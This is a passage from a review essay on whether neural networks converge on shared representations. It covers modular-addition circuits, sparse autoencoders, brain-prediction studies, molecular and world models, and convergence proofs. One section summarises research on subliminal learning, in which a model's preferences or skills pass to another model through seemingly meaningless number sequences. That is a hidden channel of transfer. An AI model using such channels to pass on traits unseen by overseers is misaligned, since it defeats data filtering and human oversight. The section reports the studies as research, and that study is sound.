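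The trained network might have the same orderly features along different axes. To check, Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer along its main directions of variation and changed the weights in random directions instead of one by one. The trained network still looked disordered, and the bred one still produced sensible variations. They got similar results for images of a butterfly and an apple, and for trained networks with ordinary ReLU units.

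So two networks can have the same design and agree on every pixel without having similar internals. This is weaker evidence against convergence among trained networks, because one of the two was bred rather than trained. Drawing one picture is also a very narrow task, and Huh and colleagues restrict their claim to systems that do many things. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but think it might equally produce more fracture.

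Their evidence about large models is indirect. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it had separate ways of computing the same sum. GPT-4 gets such sums right, but as with the skull, correct output does not reveal whether the model now has a single way of computing them. Convergence would not rule out fracture either, because all conventionally trained networks could converge on the same fractured organisation.

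Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, showed that the difference has practical effects. They retrained both kinds of network on only part of a picture, for instance to open the skull's mouth and close it again, and repeated this 30 times. The rest of the face stayed intact in the bred network but gradually decayed in the trained one. When the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side, the rest of the face decayed badly in both. New networks trained to copy the distances between the bred network's representations did better than the trained network but worse than the bred one, so part of the bred network's advantage seems to lie in the geometry that similarity scores measure.

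They also argue that a network can be well organised in more than one way. Between −1 and 1, the graph of y = |x| is a V. One network could represent it as a V whose arms go on forever, and another as one period of an endless zigzag. Both representations are unified and fit the data perfectly, so networks could still differ internally even if training always produced well-organised ones.

### Addition on a clock face

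For a few small tasks, researchers can work out nearly everything a network does. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Given two numbers a and b from 0 to 58, the networks had to output the remainder of a + b after division by 59.

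In the networks they analysed most closely, each number becomes a point on a circle:

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59

The whole number k sets the angle between consecutive numbers, and a network usually has several circles with different values of k. The "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the two angles. This requires multiplication:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

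sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Attention, which weights a transformer's inputs according to other inputs, can do the multiplication. The network then compares the total angle with the angle for each possible answer c, giving a score of cos w(a+b−c), which is highest when c is correct.

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead:

½(E(a) + E(b)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

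The midpoint lies inside the circle, at half the total angle or, if the first factor is negative, in exactly the opposite direction. Doubling the angle gives the right answer in both cases, because a difference of 180° becomes a full turn. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only has to identify the line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices around it. It can do so without multiplying, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values. The score for an answer c is approximately

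|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

Here are three sums on an ordinary 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°.

| Sum | Total angle | Midpoint's angle | Midpoint's distance from centre | Answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 120° | 60° | 0.87 | 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 10 + 3 | 30° | 15° | 0.26 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 240° | none | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows the weakness of the pizza algorithm. When two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum, so the midpoint doesn't identify the sum. Extra circles help because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. One pizza network gave the right answer for 32.8% of sums with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

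Zhong and colleagues used the same weakness to tell the algorithms apart. The score of the correct answer should depend on the gap between a and b in a pizza network but not in a clock network. On a scale from 0, where the gap determines the score, to 1, where it has no influence, their example pizza network measured 0.17 and their example clock network 0.85. When they isolated one circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

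Networks with fixed attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, but both kinds added perfectly. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they switched from pizza to clock. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

Many networks used neither algorithm. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged them along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity and lists seven studies that found it, but these percentages suggest the circle is less universal than the list implies.

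### One procedure or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 (as do 3, 10, 17 and so on) and remainder 10 when divided by 13 (as do 10, 23, 36 and so on).

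This doesn't work directly for 59, which has no smaller factors. But a unit whose activity rises and falls as a wave around the circle also picks out a regularly spaced, if fuzzy, set of numbers. Units with a different frequency pick out a different set, and the answer is the number that all the sets favour. With m frequencies f₁ to f_m and modulus n, the total score for an answer c is

h(c) = Σₗ cos(2πfₗ(c − a − b)/n)

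Every cosine is 1 at the correct answer, so the total is m, while the waves partly cancel at other answers. McCracken and colleagues proved that a number of random frequencies proportional to log n is enough, with high probability, to keep the correct answer clearly ahead. Trained networks followed this pattern over a wide range of n. In most settings, the researchers could replace the units' activity with fitted waves without losing accuracy. When n was 66, which has smaller factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact remainders.

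I find this convincing as a description of what clocks and pizzas have in common, but the template is loose. It doesn't specify which frequencies a network uses or how it combines them, so two networks could follow it without having any units in common. The number of frequencies can also depend on the design. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned vectors for the numbers use all of the roughly n/2 frequencies instead of a handful.

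Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, that clocks as originally described do not occur in practice. Before ReLU, a typical first-layer unit computes

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′)

where θ_a and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers and φ and φ′ are shifts that the unit has learned. If the shifts are equal, this becomes

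cos φ · (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) − sin φ · (sin θ_a + sin θ_b)

The two brackets are, up to a factor of 2, the coordinates of the pizza midpoint. Every such unit therefore mixes the same two numbers, and the group of units forms a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined 703 networks of four designs and found that the shifts were mostly equal or nearly equal, both in the design supposed to produce pizzas and in the one supposed to produce clocks. They also examined a group of units in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in that group, as in a pizza.

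Another of the designs receives the two numbers side by side instead of blended, and its shifts were unrelated. Its units form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, described by four coordinates. Adding these coordinates in pairs flattens the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat both shapes as one family and conclude that universality may still hold for modular addition.

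But flattening loses information. On the disc, 3 + 10 and 10 + 3 are the same point, while on the torus they are far apart, so inputs have different nearest neighbours in the two designs. Zhong and colleagues' two example networks also differ in how much their output scores depend on the gap between the numbers. Whether all these networks do the same thing depends on which differences we ignore, as it did for similarity scores.

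### What the random start changes

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Mehrer and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks were about equally accurate, but their middle and later layers had substantially different tables of distances. The networks arranged the centres of the categories similarly and differed mostly in where they placed individual pictures relative to those centres. Mahner and colleagues' universal dimensions likewise separate categories better than they separate pictures within a category.

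Random starts also affect the tools researchers use to look for shared features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for one concept. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, varying only the autoencoders' random starts. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in all of them. The language model was the same throughout, so this result isn't evidence for or against convergence between models, but it means that two models could look different merely because of how we extract their features.

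Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the disagreement matters less than you'd expect from the 30% figure. The features that recur carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's vectors and preserve its predictions. The others mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. They also tend to lie in the same subspaces from run to run, though their individual directions differ.

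One alternative is to train one set of features for several models at once, as *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* does for vision models. Dhimoila and colleagues did as well or better by training features both to translate between models and to represent the same concepts. Their method needed matching examples for as little as 1% of the data.

### Traits hidden in numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) shows a surprising effect of shared starting weights. The researchers told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. This worked when teacher and student were copies of the same model and mostly failed when they were different models. The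 main exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights.

Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a small step of training. Suppose that the teacher's weights are the student's plus a small change Δ, and let J describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A student that learns to imitate them changes its own weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

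⟨Δ, JᵀJΔ⟩ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So imitation never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training examples are about. If the two models started from different weights, Δ is no longer a small change to the student, and the argument fails. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a possible reason why similar training data don't make up for different starting weights. The link between loving owls and preferring certain digits may be an accident of the starting weights, in which case there is no reason to expect it in a network that started from different ones.

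Later work shows that shared starting weights help this transfer a great deal but are not necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that one copy of a model can pass even skill at counting letters to another copy through unrelated answers. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, about the same as the control's 9.3%.

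The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, reports transfer without LoRA. The model's standing instructions also mattered. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the instructions matched those used in training, and in 12.9% when there were none.

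In Plato's Key, a rotated vector for a fact worked about as well between model families as within them, whereas a preference encoded in digits hardly transfers between families. This difference would make sense if models share what the training data determine and differ in accidental associations. But the comparison between Qwen and Llama is not entirely fair, because Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in their own tests of Llama 3.1. Llama may be bad at subliminal learning from any teacher.

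## Convergence between systems that share less data and design

Models trained on the same web pages may form similar representations because of that data rather than because they share a model of reality. Similar designs or developer habits could also make them alike. To test how much these factors explain, researchers have to compare systems that have fewer of them in common.

Design is the easiest cause to check, because an untrained network already has its design but has learned nothing. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared 25 vision transformers and 19 language models. They rotated one model's vectors onto another's and asked whether the step from one item to another, say from cat to dog, points the same way in both:

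cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ)

The average score for steps between concepts was 0.91 for two language models, 0.73 for two vision models, and 0.49 for a language model and a vision model. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the agreement comes from training.

Design appears to matter more when similarity is measured with CKA. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a higher CKA between untrained language models than between trained ones. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three models that read text only from left to right had a higher CKA with one another than with FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. However, neighbour overlap did not separate the two groups, and width can inflate CKA. Design probably contributes to the similarity but is unlikely to explain most of it. Shared data is much harder to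 rule out as an explanation.

### Predicting a brain from a network

Brains did not learn from the web, and they have neither a transformer's layers nor its training method. To compare the two, researchers show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or monkey. They record the brain with electrodes, with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects magnetic fields outside the head, or with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue. If X holds the network's vectors and Y the recordings, they look for the weights W that minimise

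‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term, with strength λ, keeps the weights small. The researchers then use W to predict the responses to new pictures or sentences. The network's brain score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses.

Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the correlation by the geometric mean of two reliabilities, which measure how well repeated halves of the data agree, and squaring the result. For example, if the correlation were 0.6 and the reliabilities were 0.9 and 0.8, the explained variance would be 0.36/0.72, or 50%, compared with 36% without the correction.

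A brain score is more like stitching than CKA, because its linear map can select, stretch and mix the network's units and ignore anything in them that has no counterpart in the brain. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) points out that two networks can predict a neuron equally well even if one has a single unit that behaves like the neuron and the other needs a combination of many units. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, a random network predicted neurons nearly as well as a trained one only when the regression could use hundreds of units.

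Models with equal scores can differ in other ways too. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes models that predicted the responses of visual neurons about equally well. When researchers used each model to design images meant to drive a monkey's neuron to 11 chosen firing rates, some far outside its usual range, some models did better than others.

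### Language models and brain scans

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023, 22 of which used brain scores. They reasoned that if models converge on one representation of reality that brains share, then whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains. On this reasoning, brain scores should rise with model size and skill, with the variety of training tasks, and with the number of modalities.

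Several studies in the review found that larger models predict brain activity better, and one found that the score grows with the logarithm of model size. But larger models also have longer vectors, which give the regression more predictors. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions and counted only the brain activity that the untrained ones could not explain. With this correction, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, already predicted brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions. Further gains in predicting text did not raise the score.

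The evidence on training tasks is also mixed. Across 25 models, training on many kinds of written instruction raised brain scores by 6% on average, but a study that held model size constant found no significant benefit. Training on more kinds of input helped more reliably. For instance, models trained on video and sound together predicted activity in language, visual and auditory regions better than models trained on one kind of input. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that predictions based on models of video, sound and text ranked first on unfamiliar material in Algonauts 2025, a competition in predicting brain activity.

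López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally support the Platonic hypothesis, though not uniformly. That conclusion seems slightly too strong. Language models clearly contain information that predicts brain activity, but the link between model size and how well models predict it, which matters most for convergence, weakened under the best control.

People wrote the text that language models are trained on, so a model that learns to predict it will learn the distinctions people make, including those that reality does not require. Similarity between a language model and a human brain could therefore come from human habits of description, which influence both.

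### Better vision models can be worse models of the cortex

Vision should be a cleaner test because, unlike text, the light that reaches the eye has no human author. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects predicted the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a high-level visual area in primates. For some years, more accurate networks also predicted these responses better, as the Platonic hypothesis would suggest.

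The trend then reversed. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) reported that networks predicted IT neurons less accurately as their ImageNet scores improved. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same pattern in three datasets. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark, the best predictions of IT responses improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and explained about half of the variance, then declined.

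The second dataset contains recordings of neurons made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural images. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on it. Of these, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people, and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. Higher accuracy and more training data were associated with better predictions of IT among the less accurate networks, but neither size, design nor training data explained the differences among the more accurate ones.

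For the third dataset, people marked the parts of a picture they considered important for recognising the object. The best-matching network captured about half of the variation in these markings, and more accurate networks matched them less well, apparently because they also used backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. The decline isn't inevitable, since training networks to rely on the parts people had marked improved their predictions of IT neurons. But the decline counts against the idea that accuracy alone leads networks to the brain's representation.

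Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist, makes this argument in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026), which lists four gaps between vision networks and the brain. The predictive gap suggests that neuroscientists can't simply wait for AI to improve, as they could if the Platonic hypothesis held exactly for brains. Networks have explained about half of the variance in inferior temporal cortex (IT) for ten years, and nothing indicates that more data will change this. Mineault also cites Gokce and Schrimpf's finding that more training data kept making networks' behaviour more like people's, while their similarity to neurons levelled off.

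Another of the four is a gap in geometry. Muzellec and Kar reversed the usual test by predicting a network's units from recorded neurons. This was harder than predicting neurons from units, so the networks seem to have features that the brain lacks. Some units could look unpredictable because recordings sample only a small part of the cortex, but that would not explain why neurons predicted units better in networks trained to resist adversarial images (pictures with tiny changes designed to fool a network). Mineault suggests that ordinary networks learn many brittle features that brains lack.

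Other researchers have found a small set of dimensions that brains and many networks share. Mineault reconciles the two results by noting that the second result's method gives most weight to directions with a lot of variation. A network can share those directions with the brain and still have hundreds of weaker ones of its own. Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern in image and language models, which agreed on the strongest directions but not on the weaker ones.

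The geometry of the brain's responses may reflect a compromise between stability and detail. In mouse V1, the variance along the nth strongest direction of the neural response falls roughly as 1/n^α, with α close to 1. If α were smaller, tiny changes to an image could change the response abruptly, and if it were larger, the code could carry less detail. Mineault argues that networks make this trade-off differently.

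Some evidence does support convergence. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained several sizes of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels, and compared them with human fMRI and MEG recordings. The average brain score rose with size, from 0.096 for a model with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. Deeper layers best matched later brain responses. During training, the models came to resemble sensory areas first and the prefrontal cortex much later.

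This result is compatible with that of Linsley and colleagues, who compared many kinds of networks with neurons in one part of the monkey brain. Raugel and colleagues varied one design and averaged over much of the human cortex. The gain they found was small for a fiftyfold increase in size, and most of it came from areas beyond early vision. The universal dimensions that Mahner and colleagues linked to better predictions of monkey IT also had little relation to size or accuracy. Networks and brains may share a core of representations, but accuracy beyond a certain level does not seem to enlarge it.

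Vision studies have not removed every common cause either. People took most of the training photographs, usually of things they find interesting and from a person's point of view. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how much this kind of experience matters. Monkeys that had learned to sort pictures could extend many rules, such as animate versus inanimate, to new examples, but failed with categories that human culture defines. In this respect they behaved more like networks trained only on images than like humans, even though their brains are far more similar to human brains than to those networks.

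### Models of matter

Molecules allow a test in which human interests shape the inputs less. A chemist can describe ethanol by the string CCO, in a notation called SMILES, or by the positions of its atoms. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took strings as input, some took atomic coordinates, and a few were general language models.

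The main score was CKNNA, a version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours. For small molecules, models that read strings and models that read coordinates were more similar to each other than the most similar pairs of image and language models in earlier work. For proteins, models of the amino-acid sequence and models of the folded structure were nearly twice as similar as the best such pairs for small molecules. The comparison with images and captions somewhat favours the molecular models, because a string contains most of the important information about a small molecule near its resting shape, whereas a caption leaves out most of a picture.

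Materials models that predicted energies more accurately also had representations more similar to those of the best model, UMA Medium. Distance correlation, a global measure of similarity, closely followed the local measure, unlike in the image-text comparisons.

But the training data had a strong influence. An eSEN model and an EqV2 model, which have different designs, were more alike when both were trained on the OMat24 dataset than two eSEN models trained on different datasets. The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it is stuck in a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve although a better one exists. The common-cause explanation fits at least as well, because MACE-OFF was trained on small organic molecules and most of the others on materials, and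 MACE-OFF also differed from a model of very similar design that was trained on materials.

In the most revealing test, the researchers took models trained mainly on materials and gave them OMol25, a set of large, complex molecules unlike their training data.

| | Familiar materials (OMat24) | Unfamiliar molecules (OMol25) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong models | similar to one another | nearly all models perform poorly |
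| Weak models | differ in many ways | contain nearly the same limited information |
| Models group mainly by | training data | design |

On the unfamiliar molecules, the models' representations agreed because they had all lost the same information. High similarity can therefore reflect shared failures, so studies of convergence need to check accuracy on the same inputs. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that today's models of matter are limited by their data and do not yet capture a universal structure, although they still expect better models to approach one.

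Besides shared datasets, a shared method of calculating training data could explain why models agree even on familiar materials. Models of atoms in space mostly learn from energies calculated with density functional theory, an approximation to quantum mechanics, and many of the materials models rely on the same version of it. They could be converging on the approximation, including its errors, rather than on how matter behaves.

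### Simulators that respond to actions

A world model has to predict what will happen after an action, which depends on how the world works as well as how it looks. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested whether such models converge. Each of theirs had a frozen image encoder, which turned a video frame into vectors z, and a predictor ψ, a transformer with six layers. The predictor learned to minimise

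E ‖ψ(z up to now, actions up to now) − z of the next frame‖²

The predictors all had the same design, but the encoders came from four families: DINOv2 in four sizes, SigLIP, MAE and ResNet. The first three are vision transformers that were trained on images in different ways, whereas ResNet is convolutional. The researchers trained a predictor on each encoder in five simulated environments, with tasks such as steering a point through a maze, pushing an object and handling a rope. They measured neighbour overlap inside the predictors, using the one built on the smallest DINOv2 as the reference because it planned best.

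Over ten passes through the training data, the predictors built on SigLIP and MAE generally became more similar to the reference. After one pass, they usually overlapped less with the reference than their encoders did, and the overlap then often rose again, so they did not simply copy their encoders' similarity. Training for up to 50 passes did not bring steady convergence, as overlap sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes levelled off.

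The ResNet predictor stayed far from the others throughout, which seems to reflect the encoder's design independently of skill. It planned poorly in most environments, so its distance could be another case of weak models differing from strong ones. In the maze, however, it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the predictors built on the three larger DINOv2 encoders, which were much closer to the reference.

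Li, Ma and colleagues also stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and used the hybrid to plan. The table gives success rates in the maze and in a second navigation task, Wall.

| First half | Second half | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, intact | | 100% | 90% |
| SigLIP, intact | | 100% | 86% |
| MAE, intact | | 88% | 56% |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
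| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

Planning requires the model to feed its own predictions back in for several steps, so small errors add up. The success of most hybrids in the maze is therefore good evidence of compatibility. The paper's "retention" score overstates the results for Wall, because it divides a hybrid's success rate by the product of the two intact models' rates. For DINOv2 and SigLIP on Wall, the score is 0.62/(0.90 × 0.86) ≈ 0.80, although the hybrid's success rate was more than a quarter lower than either intact model's. The connecting maps were also small trained networks rather than rotations, so the maps themselves could account for more of the hybrids' success.

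These predictors differed in little besides their encoders. They had the same design and objective, and their data came from the same environment. The experiment shows that different visual inputs can lead to similar predictive states, but not that independently built world models would converge. Sharing data and predictor design does not guarantee similarity either, since the ResNet version still differed from the others.

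### The same world through different data

To separate common data from common reality, researchers could train networks of the same design on non-overlapping records of one world. Suppose networks A and B learn from two such sets of records. Network A′ learns from A's data with a different random start, and network C learns from an equal amount of data about a world with different regularities. If s is the similarity between two networks on the same test inputs, the part of it that survives a change of data is

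(s_AB − s_AC) / (s_AA′ − s_AC)

If the similarity were 0.50 between A and A′, 0.42 between A and B, and 0.10 between A and C, the result would be (0.42 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10) = 0.8. A value near 1 would favour the explanation that the networks represent a common reality, while a value near 0 would mean that their similarity came mostly from peculiarities of their data. The Platonic hypothesis also predicts that the value will rise as the networks learn from more data.

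Removing duplicates alone would not make the data independent. Two halves of Wikipedia have no article in common, but they follow the same conventions and share many editors, so networks trained on them could converge by learning these common features. The records should come from different processes. For example, one dataset could contain photographs that people chose to take, and the other footage from cameras that nobody aimed.

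Some studies have made parts of this comparison. Early experiments found that image classifiers trained on different photographs have similar early layers and increasingly different later ones. Raugel and colleagues came closer by training three DINOv3 models of the same size from scratch, each on 10 million images. One model learned from human-centred pictures, including Instagram posts and street views, another from satellite images and the third from microscope images of cells. The type of image affected every measure of similarity to the brain, and the largest models trained on the most human-centred images scored highest.

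That result shows that data matter, but not whether a common reality matters too. The volunteers in the brain scanner looked at everyday scenes, which were unfamiliar to a network trained only on images of cells. The three collections also show different parts of the world, so the networks trained on them could differ even if each had learned its own part perfectly. Raugel and colleagues compared each network with the brain, but the test requires comparing networks with one another.

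Simulated environments are probably the best place to run the full test. Researchers can generate as many separate recordings as they like, change the physics to make a different world, and check a network's representation against the true state of the simulation. Checking against the true state would also reveal when networks are alike because they have all missed the same things, as the models of matter were on unfamiliar molecules.

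## Proofs that training has a single limit

Even if networks keep growing more alike, experiments cannot show where the trend ends, because nobody can train a network perfectly on unlimited data. Mathematics can describe that end point, at least for simplified worlds and training. Every such theorem still allows the resulting representations to differ in some ways, so "a single limit" can mean several things. The table lists four meanings, from strictest to loosest.

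| The limit is unique up to | Two perfectly trained networks share | They may differ in |
|---|---|---|
| a rotation | every distance | the direction of the axes |
| an increasing function of distance | the order of all distances, and so all nearest neighbours | how much further apart one pair is than another |
| an invertible linear map | whatever a weighted sum can read from the vectors | distances and neighbours |
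| a one-to-one relabelling | the information | the whole geometry |

The Platonic hypothesis in its ideal form belongs in the first row.

### A world of three events

Huh and colleagues derived a limit for an idealised world and offer it as one candidate for the shared representation. The world is a sequence of separate events, each with exactly one photograph and one word, neither of which any other event shares. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations. The two observations in a positive pair are close together in time, and those in a negative pair come from unrelated times. The learner has to tell the two kinds of pair apart using only the inner product of the vectors it assigns to the two observations.

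Suppose a share q of the pairs is positive. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a pair (a, b) is positive are

q · P(a, b) / ((1 − q) · P(a) · P(b))

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a positive pair consists of a and b, while P(a) and P(b) are their overall frequencies. For the best possible learner, the inner product equals the logarithm of these odds:

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + log [q / (1 − q)]

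The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive when they occur together more often than independent events would, zero when they are independent, and negative when they occur together less often. The second term is the same for every pair and cancels when we compute distances.

Take an invented world with three events, in which a dog, a wolf or a lorry appears. Out of every 16 positive pairs, the combinations occur this often:

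| | Dog | Wolf | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wolf | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lorry | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The rows add up to 4, 4 and 8, so the overall frequencies are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Dog and wolf make up 1/16 of the pairs, exactly what independence predicts, so their PMI is 0. Dog and lorry also make up 1/16, but independence predicts 1/8, so with logarithms to base 2 their PMI is −1. If the learner sees two positive pairs for every negative one, the constant is log₂ 2 = 1, and the inner products are:

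| | Dog | Wolf | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wolf | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Lorry | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |

The vectors for dog and wolf are therefore 60° apart, and the vector for lorry is perpendicular to both. The squared distance from dog to wolf is 2, and the squared distance from dog to lorry is 3.58.

Suppose one network is trained only on photographs and another only on words. Each event has one photograph and one word, so photographs occur together exactly as often as the corresponding words do. Both networks must therefore arrive at the same table of inner products, which determines their vectors up to a rotation or reflection.

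The proof also requires that vectors with these inner products exist, and for some tables they don't. Huh and colleagues show that they exist if every event recurs often enough and pairs of different events have similar PMIs. The three-event world doesn't meet this condition, because each event would have to recur at four times the chance rate and the actual rates are 2 and 1.5 times chance. The vectors exist anyway, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

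The phrase "model of reality" overstates what this limit contains. The limit records how often pairs of events occur close together, but not which comes first or whether one causes the other. A learner that uses a longer time window to decide which events are close will also have a different table of these frequencies.

### When observations lose information

Suppose writers in this world use the word "animal" for both dogs and wolves. Out of 16 pairs of words, six are now animal–animal, six are lorry–lorry, and four combine an animal with a lorry. Repeating the calculation gives an inner product of 1.58 for animal with animal and for lorry with lorry, and 0 for animal with lorry. The text network puts dogs and wolves at the same point, while the image network keeps them apart. Across the three events, the CKA of these two perfect networks is about 0.90, and more training cannot raise it.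 Huh and colleagues expect this kind of cap when observations are lossy.

The proof also assumes that observations involve no chance. Some randomness is harmless, but random variation causes problems when both members of a positive pair share it. If writers choose between "dog" and "hound" independently each time they mention a dog, the frequencies change in proportion and both words get the same vector. But if each document sticks to one of the words, "dog" and "hound" never occur together, so their PMI is minus infinity and the text network has to push two words with the same meaning as far apart as it can.

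### Training on two views of a scene

A theorem from October 2026 builds on that distinction. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, study joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which learn to predict the representation of one input from that of another. In the version they analyse, the encoder simply learns to give both members of a positive pair nearly the same vector. It could do so by giving every input the same vector, so a second requirement rules that out. In the case with a full proof, every coordinate must average zero and have a variance of 1, and no two coordinates may be correlated. This is called whitening. The encoder h then minimises

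E ‖h(z) − h(z′)‖²

over positive pairs of world states z and z′.

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, in which every photograph or text determines the state it came from. It also assumes that positive pairs connect any given two states as often in one modality as in another, that training reaches the optimum, and that the optimum is unique up to a rotation. Under these assumptions, encoders trained separately on different modalities learn the same representations up to a single rotation.

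If a photograph determines its state, an encoder for photographs is a function of that state written in other coordinates. The same holds for texts. Both encoders have the same positive pairs, so they solve the same minimisation problem. If all solutions to that problem are rotations of one another, so are the two encoders.

Most of the difficulty is in the assumption that the solution is unique. The solution depends on a matrix whose entry for each pair of states is the pair's probability divided by the square root of the product of the two states' frequencies. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is always 1 and belongs to the constant function, which whitening excludes. Each remaining eigenvalue μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … measures how well one distinction between states is preserved from one member of a pair to the other. An encoder with k dimensions keeps the k best-preserved distinctions, and its loss is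 2 · Σ(1 − μᵢ). The solution is unique up to a rotation if μₖ is strictly greater than μₖ₊₁, a condition known as a spectral gap.

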